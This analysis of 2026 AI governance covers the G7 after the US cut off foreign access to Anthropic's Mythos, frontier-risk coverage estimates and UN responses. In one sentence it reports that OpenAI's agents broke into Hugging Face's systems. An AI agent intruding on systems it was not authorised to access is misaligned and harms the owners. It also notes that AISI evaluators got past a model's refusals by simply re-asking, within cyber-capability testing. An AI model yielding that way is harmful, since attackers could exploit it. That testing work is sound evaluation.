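Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Mythos looks for flaws in computer code, which can help people defend or attack a network. Cybersecurity experts feared that it could make attacks on banks much more powerful, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. But Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Some of these organisations worked in health care, communications, power or water.

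President Trump's order cited national security without specifying the concern. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the order covered all non-Americans, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking other countries, because it would also have had to identify the foreigners among its users in the United States. This is probably why it suspended all users on Friday 12 June.

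For these two models, the US government's order at first treated citizens of other G7 countries, such as Canada, like any other foreigners, including citizens of rivals such as China. Yet part of the case for small groups of similar states is that their members can trust one another with sensitive technology.

### The talks on "trusted partners"

The Jerusalem Post, citing three unnamed diplomats, reported that several delegations discussed wider access to American companies' advanced models with American representatives, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner on Monday 15 June. The diplomats described a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use the models. G7 countries could then have strengthened their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China.

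One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. If the United States approved whole countries, it could ask their governments for something in return, such as rules on security or testing. If it approved companies one at a time, a French bank might qualify on its own record, and the French government would have little role in the deal.

The White House neither confirmed nor denied the plan. An official said that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still committed to dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

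The wars in Iran and Ukraine took up most of the summit. The leaders left AI to the last day, when they held one session on it and another on economic growth, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *The Latest* (2026). In their joint statement that day, they promised to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They also said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

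These are instructions to study a problem, and no government had to change a law or share a model. But the G7's 2023 mandate was just as modest, and it led to the code of conduct.

The leaders were still discussing the trusted-partner scheme when they issued the statement, and the G7 does not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. Foreigners may still have gained access, because the US government could relax its order, or make separate arrangements with governments and companies, without any G7 agreement.

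### The laboratories' proposals

The AI session was a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also included the heads of six smaller developers, one from each G7 country other than the United States: Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (United Kingdom).

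The lunch took place behind closed doors. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada supported the idea. Altman proposed an international forum for testing AI. Neither proposal produced anything binding.

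By custom, any G7 member can block a text, so Italy formally has as much say as the United States. A US-led coalition would presumably give the United States more control over the rules and over who may join.

Amodei and Hassabis also had commercial reasons to want an agreement among allies. Anthropic had just lost all its customers for its best models, and an agreement on which foreigners the United States could trust might have brought many of them back. These motives don't make the proposal wrong, since American companies develop many of the leading models and rules that the US government opposed would be hard to apply to them.

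### Access as a benefit of membership

The trusted-partner talks suggest how a small group could get states to accept stricter rules. Economists use the term "club good" for a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. Koremenos and colleagues expected such benefits to give outsiders a reason to meet a group's conditions. The G7's existing AI texts offer almost no such benefits, because anyone can read the code of conduct and any company can follow it.

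Access to a frontier model is different because the developer can switch it off, at least while the model runs on the developer's own computers. A group could use this in four steps:

1. The members agree on rules, for example on protecting models from theft, testing them and reporting incidents.
2. A government that adopts the rules gains access to the models for its agencies, companies and researchers.
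3. The group checks whether the government is applying the rules.
4. A government that stops applying them loses access after a warning.

Governments could want access to a model so that hospitals or power companies can use it, or so that regulators can examine it. The EU, for instance, was seeking access to Mythos to study its implications. Access for testing fits most easily with safety rules, because a government needs it to check a developer's claims.

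Whether the benefit justifies joining depends on how reliable it is and what else is available. Suppose access to the best models is worth 10 units a year to a government, and following the group's rules is a burden of 6 units. Joining is worthwhile if access is certain, but if access has only a probability p of lasting, the expected benefit is 10p, and joining is worthwhile only when p is above 60%.

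Now suppose that the government can get a weaker model elsewhere, worth A units, without accepting the rules. Membership then adds only 10 − A, and joining pays when p × (10 − A) is more than 6:

| Value of the alternative | What membership adds | How reliable access must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Above 60% |
| 2 | 8 | Above 75% |
| 3 | 7 | Above 86% |
| 5 | 5 | Joining never pays |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm from a sudden cut-off. A country whose water companies have built their security around a model may be worse off after losing it than if they had never used it. Including that harm would raise the required reliability further.

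A cut-off like the one in June weakens the incentive by making access look less reliable and by giving other countries a reason to invest in alternatives, which makes membership less valuable later. Those alternatives could come from China or from the G7 countries' own developers.

Access to frontier models gives the United States little reason to accept rules, since it already has the models. This is a serious limitation because many rules on frontier AI would have to apply to American developers. The other members would need to offer the United States something else, such as access to their markets or cooperation on security.

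The FATF's members decide together which countries to list, so no single government controls who gets a clean record. At Évian, by contrast, the diplomats took their request mainly to one member's commerce secretary. A group could make access more dependable by publishing the conditions, deciding jointly who meets them and requiring notice before access is withdrawn. That would require the United States to give up some control over its export policy, which would be a lot to ask when it believes national security is at stake.

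### European and Canadian worries

Zach Meyers, research director at CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the suspension showed that countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access to advanced models. He told Chan there was general anxiety in Europe about relying on other countries for important infrastructure, and "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is".

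Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar argument on his way to the summit. He said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and in a speech in Dublin he called "unhindered access to AI" a requirement of sovereignty.

These worries predated the order. About a week before the suspension, Canada announced a plan to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. The European Commission had also presented a package to support European AI. The suspension gave both plans a much clearer justification.

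Some companies stood to gain from the anxiety, including Cohere, which had bought the German developer Aleph Alpha earlier in the year. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wanted to extend the company's partnerships to all G7 countries and spoke of a global standard that "guarantees ownership of models, data, and local compute". A country that bought such a system could keep running it whatever the US government decided, though it might be weaker than the best American models.

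Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, instead argued that the United States and the EU would have to be strong partners on AI because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected, according to B.T. She said it was therefore in both sides' interest that people and companies could use the best models safely.

Her argument is strongest on cybersecurity. If a European bank cannot use the best tools to find its weaknesses, an attack on it could also harm American banks. The argument is weaker for ordinary commercial uses, where an American company might even benefit if its European competitors had to use an older model.

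A government can reasonably do both, asking for access now and paying for an alternative in case it later loses that access. But the more it spends on the alternative, the less it will give up for a place among the trusted partners.

### Canada's technology stability board

As public alarm about AI grew in September, Canada proposed an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about the board that day. He had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

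Carney had suggested a global body like the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates national regulators. The G20 created it in 2009 to replace a smaller forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier, and the board's members include China. It is therefore another G7 project that later grew to include more countries.

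The comparison is limited because the Financial Stability Board doesn't approve banks' products before they go on sale. A body that evaluated models before release would need companies to give it access, and governments would have to decide what to do when a model did badly.

Canada was also working with individual allies, which it could do without waiting for the rest of the G7. On 13 October, during Solomon's visit to London, it renewed an AI security partnership with Britain (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

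### The digital ministers' meeting of 20 October

The G7's digital and technology ministers had already addressed AI security on 29 May in their *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026). In the section on secure AI, they begin with the technology's benefits, then recognise that AI systems "may introduce and be subject to certain risks", such as design flaws and cybersecurity weaknesses (English text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications).

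The ministers met again online on 20 October to follow up on that declaration and the Évian summit. France chaired the meeting and issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the statement in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, based on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

The statement divides the risks into two groups. The first is risks from the models themselves, including cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The second is risks from people who misuse the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The G7's 2023 code had already covered most of these risks.

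The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before putting a model on the market. They saw some convergence between members' domestic approaches. The statement also calls for a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. It doesn't appear to set a deadline for reporting incidents or name an office to receive reports.

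In a small example of path dependence, the ministers looked to existing bodies for most of the practical work. They listed the international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, several standards organisations, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan. A new institution would start a contest over its design and leadership, whereas Japan already helps run the Hiroshima process and can bring it into the existing arrangements.

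#### The option of a high-level group

The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, which consists of national cybersecurity agencies
- the Cyber Expert Group, with specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track

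A new model that could break into banking software would concern all four tracks, and officials in one might not know what those in another had learned. The statement therefore raises the option of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the tracks, including when a serious, fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several of them.

The ministers considered creating the group but did not decide to do so. It would also have a much smaller role than Canada's proposed board, since it would coordinate officials and not necessarily test models.

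The form of the October text is another reason for caution. The May declaration begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", but in October France issued a statement as chair. A chair's statement usually describes a discussion without committing every participant to each sentence. The October statement attributes only to the French presidency the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are inherently global. Some members may have disagreed with that view, or the ministers may have had too little time to negotiate a joint text.

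Participation also varied by subject. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the part of the meeting about protecting young people online. Only the G7 countries, the EU and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security. South Korea was absent from that discussion, although it had co-hosted the 2024 summit on frontier AI and belonged to the network whose work the ministers wanted to use.

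### A wider declaration without most of the G7

Three weeks later, France took some of the same ideas to a different group. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories on 9 November. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI but not Google, and four civil society organisations.

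The declaration repeats the French presidency's point about global risks almost word for word. The United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan did not sign that day, though the text remained open for others to sign.

| | Évian leaders' statement | October chair's statement | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 June | 20 October | 9 November |
| Issued by | G7 leaders | The French chair | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil society organisations |
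| Sharing information | Closer coordination in general | A need for a coordinated approach to risks and incidents | Publication of non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format |
| Next step | Studies of the effects on finance, productivity and jobs | Options, including a high-level group | A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk |

The Paris signatories promised more than the G7 had in June or October. They planned a public collection of evaluation material, which could include tests and results. They also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. How much this requires of a company depends on the standards its national authorities have adopted.

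As with the AI summits, the organisers could publish the text with whoever was willing to sign. This let them go further than the G7, but the US government, which has the most influence over several of the companies that signed, did not sign.

### The arguments for and against using the G7

Supporters of the G7's role can point out that it includes the government with authority over the leading American developers and several of the governments that most want their models. Within three days of the suspension, allied delegations were discussing it in person with the American commerce secretary. Two days later, the leaders had lunch with the heads of the laboratories. A body with 193 members would have struggled to arrange either meeting so quickly.

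The October statement describes the G7 as having a "unique role" in coordinating like-minded states on the security of frontier models. The need for secrecy is a good reason to give the G7 this role, as it was for limiting the most sensitive model tests to the British and American institutes. Amodei and Hassabis went further and wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would also shape the rules for others.

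Critics doubt that such a coalition would serve all its members. The leading AI companies asked for international rules at Évian, but Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, observed that American strategic interests had a growing influence on those rules. Meyers's point about vulnerability applies within the G7 too, since membership did not protect Canada or France from the June order. Carney supported the idea of an international body but did not want Canada to rely on any one supplier in the meantime.

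B.T. also notes that the G7 has no formal powers. It can't require the United States to keep a model available or any developer to report an incident. If the risks are global, as France maintained, a group of seven leaves out many of the people who could cause or suffer from them.

The events of 2026 suggest that the G7 is better suited to urgent talks among allies than to writing rules. It brought the right people together within days, but four months after Évian its ministers were still considering options for coordination. In 2023 the group took not much longer than that to finish a detailed code, but the code was voluntary and meant for companies. Sharing information on serious incidents and guaranteeing access to models would require more from governments.

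Under the usual rotation, the United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in January 2027. The US government, which issued the June order, will then set the agenda and decide whether the members continue discussing the high-level group.

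## How much frontier risk a group of rich democracies can cover

Seven governments may seem too few to deal with the risks of frontier models if those risks are global, as the French presidency maintained in October 2026. The usual reply is that a handful of countries host nearly all the companies, computing power and chip suppliers behind frontier AI, so rules agreed among those countries would reach most of the risk. This argument works fairly well for the newest models but much less well for models a few months old, and it depends almost entirely on the United States.

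### From development to risk

Coverage is the share of frontier AI development, or of its risk, that falls under the jurisdiction of a forum's members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives two reasons it might be high. Training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres, so governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only 1 to 3 manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

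Belfield assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models. The argument would weaken if developers learned to train much better models with less computing power, or to spread training over many small sites.

Even if all this is right, it shows only that a few governments can regulate most frontier development. How much risk they remove also depends on whether companies follow the rules and whether the rules work:

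share of total risk removed = coverage × compliance × effectiveness

Suppose that developers in member countries account for 85% of the risk, that 80% of this comes from developers who comply, and that the rules halve the risk from those developers. The group then removes 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 34% of the total. A forum that writes only voluntary texts can therefore cover most of the risk and still remove little of it.

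### Where companies build models, where people use them and where harm occurs

A company in California could train a model that a gang in a second country uses to attack a network, causing a hospital in a third country to lose its records. All three governments would have an interest in the case, but very different powers over it.

If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the US government can require the company to watch for misuse and ban the gang, wherever it is. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the US government can act only before release. After that, the country where the gang operates has most of the power to stop it. The country with the hospital may have no say at either stage.

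How much frontier risk a group covers depends on whether one counts the development of models or the people they could harm. Most development of the strongest models takes place in G7 countries, but these countries have only about a tenth of the world's people. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the reasons researchers give for international agreements: harm could cross borders, checking compliance involves a global supply chain, and competing states may neglect safety.

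It can be unclear which country AI is developed in. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts activities in four positions, while Vietnamese companies hold one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection by itself gives a government control.

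### The figures for 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the notable models each country released in 2025. The research group Epoch AI scores models on a common capability scale, and its *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The table combines these figures with the main steps in making chips, sorted by where the companies have their headquarters.

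| Share of | G7 | G7 without the US | OECD | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 60% | 3% | 65% | 34% | None listed |
| Ten highest-scoring models, May 2026 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72–90% | 18% at most | 72–90% | About 10% | Part of the other 18% |
| Design of AI chips | Most | Little | Most | Small | Little |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | None | None | All | None | None |
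| Manufacture of leading AI chips | Little | Little | Little | Little | Almost all |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | A minority | Little | Nearly all | Little | Little |

The first row covers 89 notable models: 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. A model with authors in two countries can count twice. Not all notable models are at the frontier, which is why the G7's share rises from 60% in the first row to 100% in the second.

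The range for the G7's share of computing power is wide because the United States has 72% and China about 10%, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The G7 would reach 90% only if its other six members had all of that remainder. Its share is probably much closer to 72%, since Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in large AI computing clusters as of May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

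China's share depends on the measure:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.
- About 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself.
- China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, many of them less powerful models, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Epoch's analysis.

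All of these figures could be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because information about the clusters is hard to get.

In the lower rows of the table, the OECD has a clear advantage over the G7 because its members include the Netherlands, home of ASML, and South Korea, whose companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory. But the most concentrated step is controlled by TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, a member of neither forum. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, as Epoch AI describes. It has done some of its production in the United States since 2025, so the share of manufacturing located in G7 countries is starting to grow.

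### What is left without the United States

Without the United States, the G7's share of notable models falls from 60% to 3%. Its share of computing power falls to 18% at most, and it has none of the ten highest-scoring models. (Epoch's list credits Google DeepMind's models to the United States, although the company has its headquarters in London. Counting them as British would improve the other six members' position, but their owner would still be American.)

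This dependence has been growing. 何 reports that the United States obtained 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

The coverage argument therefore mostly supports American regulation. A US law on frontier developers would cover nearly as much development as a G7 agreement. A G7 agreement would cover very little if the US government did not apply it, because the other members have few frontier developers of their own.

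The other six G7 members can still contribute. Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and chemicals for chipmaking, and Germany's Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. Governments can also set conditions for selling a model in their markets, as the EU does. Common rules would leave developers fewer places to move to avoid strict ones. These are good reasons to involve allies, but they have more to do with making American rules effective than with increasing the share of development covered.

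### What lies outside

#### Chinese developers

China has far less computing power than the United States, and its largest data centres are much smaller. Only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres were in China in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Epoch estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

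The gap between Chinese and American models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained its model with less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. China's small share of the world's chips is therefore a poor measure of its share of the risk.

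The comparison also shows a weakness in rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch's figures put GPT-5 above that threshold and Kimi K2.5 below it. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ in proposals for international agreements, and under most of these proposals the number would be revised as training becomes more efficient. A lower threshold covers more of the models that matter, but it also applies to more developers in more countries, so a small group of countries covers a smaller share of those developers.

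#### Open models

The gap between the best open models and the best closed ones has been a few months on every recent measure:

| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

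*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the lag behind the true frontier could be longer, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

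The cyber figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. Open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

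AISI warns that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. The American institute, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The gap could therefore widen again, but these figures give no reason to expect it to last for years.

After an open model is released, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its users or restore safeguards that somebody has removed. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. Running an attack with that model cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

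Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Some open models come from companies that the G7 could regulate, such as Amazon, but the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of frontier models reportedly does not cover open models so far. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes the low price of open models as a challenge to an American strategy built on frontier models. If new rules made American models harder or more expensive to use, some customers would probably switch to Chinese ones.

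#### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. In April 2026, Epoch wrote that US export controls generally permitted this, with some restrictions on the customer and the use. But since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

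The United States can control rented computing more easily than smuggled chips, because it can put pressure on the data centre's owner, who will want to buy more chips. But the number of owners is likely to grow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. It lists very large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Of these countries, only Canada is in the G7, and only Canada and South Korea are in the OECD.

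### How coverage shrinks

Suppose a new model brings a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into networks. At first, models under the group's jurisdiction create 85 units of risk a month and models outside it create 15, so coverage is 85%. After d months, an open model gains the same capability. The risk outside the group then grows by 10 units each month as more people use the open model, while the risk inside stays the same. Coverage after t months, once t is greater than d, is:

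coverage = 85 ÷ (100 + 10 × (t − d))

| Delay before an open model catches up | At release | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 85% | 71% | 47% | 28% |
| 7 months | 85% | 85% | 57% | 31% |
| 12 months | 85% | 85% | 85% | 39% |

All these numbers are assumptions. The 4- and 7-month delays match AISI's range for cyber capability, and the 12-month delay shows what a longer lead would achieve. Nobody has measured how quickly the outside risk grows, and the result depends heavily on it. If that risk grew by 2 units a month instead of 10, coverage after two years with a 4-month delay would be 61%, not 28%.

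The table follows a single capability. When a developer in a member country releases a stronger model, coverage of its new capabilities starts again at 85%. The group can therefore cover most of the frontier for years while steadily losing control of capabilities that were once at the frontier.

How much this gap matters depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the newest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time of this kind. The gap would offer less protection against a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Governments can't develop and stockpile vaccines against every possible pathogen in four months, and the model would remain dangerous even after newer models had surpassed it.

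### Controlling chips instead of models

The group could reach developers outside it by controlling their access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add random audits and security features built into the chips.

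This resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, but Belfield adds a second institution, a joint public-private project run by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. As training became too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, access to chips would give others a reason to take part. Belfield sees agreements with adversaries as the project's last phase.

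Controlling chips requires a different group from the G7. The essential members would be the United States for design, Taiwan for manufacturing, the Netherlands for lithography machines, South Korea for memory, and Japan for equipment and materials. Only the United States and Japan are in the G7, and Taiwan is in none of the three forums.

Existing American controls give some idea of what such an agreement could achieve. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. This limits both what models Chinese companies can train and how many copies they can run. But their best models are still only months behind, so the controls have held back Chinese computing power much more than Chinese models.

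Smuggling also weakens the controls. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines whether regulators could check where chips are, which would make smuggling harder to hide. Location checks would not help with chips China makes itself or with a model anyone can download.

The Chinese government may also be limiting imports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If that is right, threatening to withhold chips may be less effective than Belfield's plan assumes.

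### An agreement led by the United States and China

The other way to deal with China, the largest outsider, is to admit it. In the 2025 count, the United States and China released 90% of the notable models, compared with 60% for the G7 and 65% for the OECD. They also have about 82% of the computing power added since 2022. The writer Poleg, using Epoch's data, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. By these measures, a group of these two dissimilar states can cover more development than the OECD's 38 mostly similar members, which supports Naím's advice to choose members by their effect on the problem.

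The most detailed plan is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until developers can build it safely. Their draft treaty would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²²
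- restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify
- prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites
- put a council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members

The training limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each used at least four times the computation it allows. The treaty would also aim for worldwide membership, offering benefits to states that joined and sanctioning those that refused. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but there was no global enforcement, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

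They acknowledge major drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They also concede that the political will does not exist. A G7 agreement on testing would be far easier to reach but do far less, so the two proposals are hard to compare on coverage alone.

### Does partial coverage buy time or speed up a race?

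Supporters of starting with a small group can accept most of these limits, because the benefits don't require coverage to last. Four to seven months of warning is useful if governments spend it fixing weak systems. Rules on the leading developers also let inspectors learn which tests work, and other countries could adopt the methods later without accepting the group's politics.

Critics reply that rules that bind only one side can use up the lead that makes them possible. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a new rule requires two months of testing before each release. If companies can train the next model while they test the current one, their public lead shrinks by two months only once. If they have to finish testing first, they lose two months with every generation, and the lead is gone after three. They would lose less if their competitors learn from American releases,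 because a delay would then slow both sides.

A group can also push its rivals to develop AI faster. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) urges democracies to build AI infrastructure together and describes "a narrow window to pull ahead". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to want more Chinese-made chips and fewer restrictions on Chinese developers.

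The danger of a race probably depends on what the group does. China was investing heavily in AI before any of these proposals, and a rule that American companies must test their models gives it little new reason to speed up. A plan to deny China chips while allies train stronger models together gives it a strong reason to do so. Chip controls extend a small group's reach the furthest, but they are also the measure most likely to provoke the states outside it.

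## How the United Nations, China and excluded states responded

Governments outside the G7 and the OECD often complain that they had no say in the first rules for AI, even though it will affect their people. The UN warned in a 2024 press release that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say", according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

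Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* links these countries' choice of the UN to their experience with tax policy. The OECD led talks on taxing multinational companies, and many developing countries think the result divides taxing rights unfairly. They are now pursuing a UN convention to correct it. They hope to avoid the same problem with AI by taking part before they depend on technology and rules they did not help develop.

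The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Governments routinely regulate their own companies without consulting other countries, and a voluntary code that asks American developers to test their models does not restrict anyone in Kenya or Peru. The objection is stronger against a rule that decides who may buy chips or use a model, because it restricts people in countries that had no vote on it.

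Universal membership makes states more equal, which benefits small ones. But it only partly answers a complaint made on behalf of people, because many UN members do not hold free elections and their citizens may still have no say through their governments.

### The UN's count

The best-known evidence for the complaint comes from an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined which of the 193 UN member states were party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven states were party to all of them, 68 to some and 118 to none. Most of the 118 were developing countries, often called the Global South.

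The seven initiatives were the OECD principles, the G20's version of them, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration by GPAI ministers, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. No country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven, because one was a G7 statement. The first figure therefore mostly reflects which initiatives were chosen for the sample.

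The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on what the advisory body left out. In a footnote, it excluded the UNESCO Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions. If it had included any of these, almost every state would have been party to at least one text. The sample also has no purely regional texts, such as the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, which appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). These choices are reasonable for a study of forums outside the UN, but 118 is not a count of states with no voice on AI anywhere.

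Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly*, a commentary on the draft report, replied that it made sense for G7 members to take the lead because AI had advanced the most in their countries. By that reasoning, China should also have been among the leaders.

The count of excluded countries is also out of date. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, wrote in January 2026 that 118 countries "remain excluded" from international AI initiatives. But 58 countries had endorsed the Paris statement by then, and 89 endorsed the New Delhi declaration soon afterwards. Those texts require little of governments, as do most of the seven initiatives in the original count.

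### What the UN created

The General Assembly passed two non-binding resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, adopted in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China proposed the second, adopted in July, on helping countries build the capacity to use AI.

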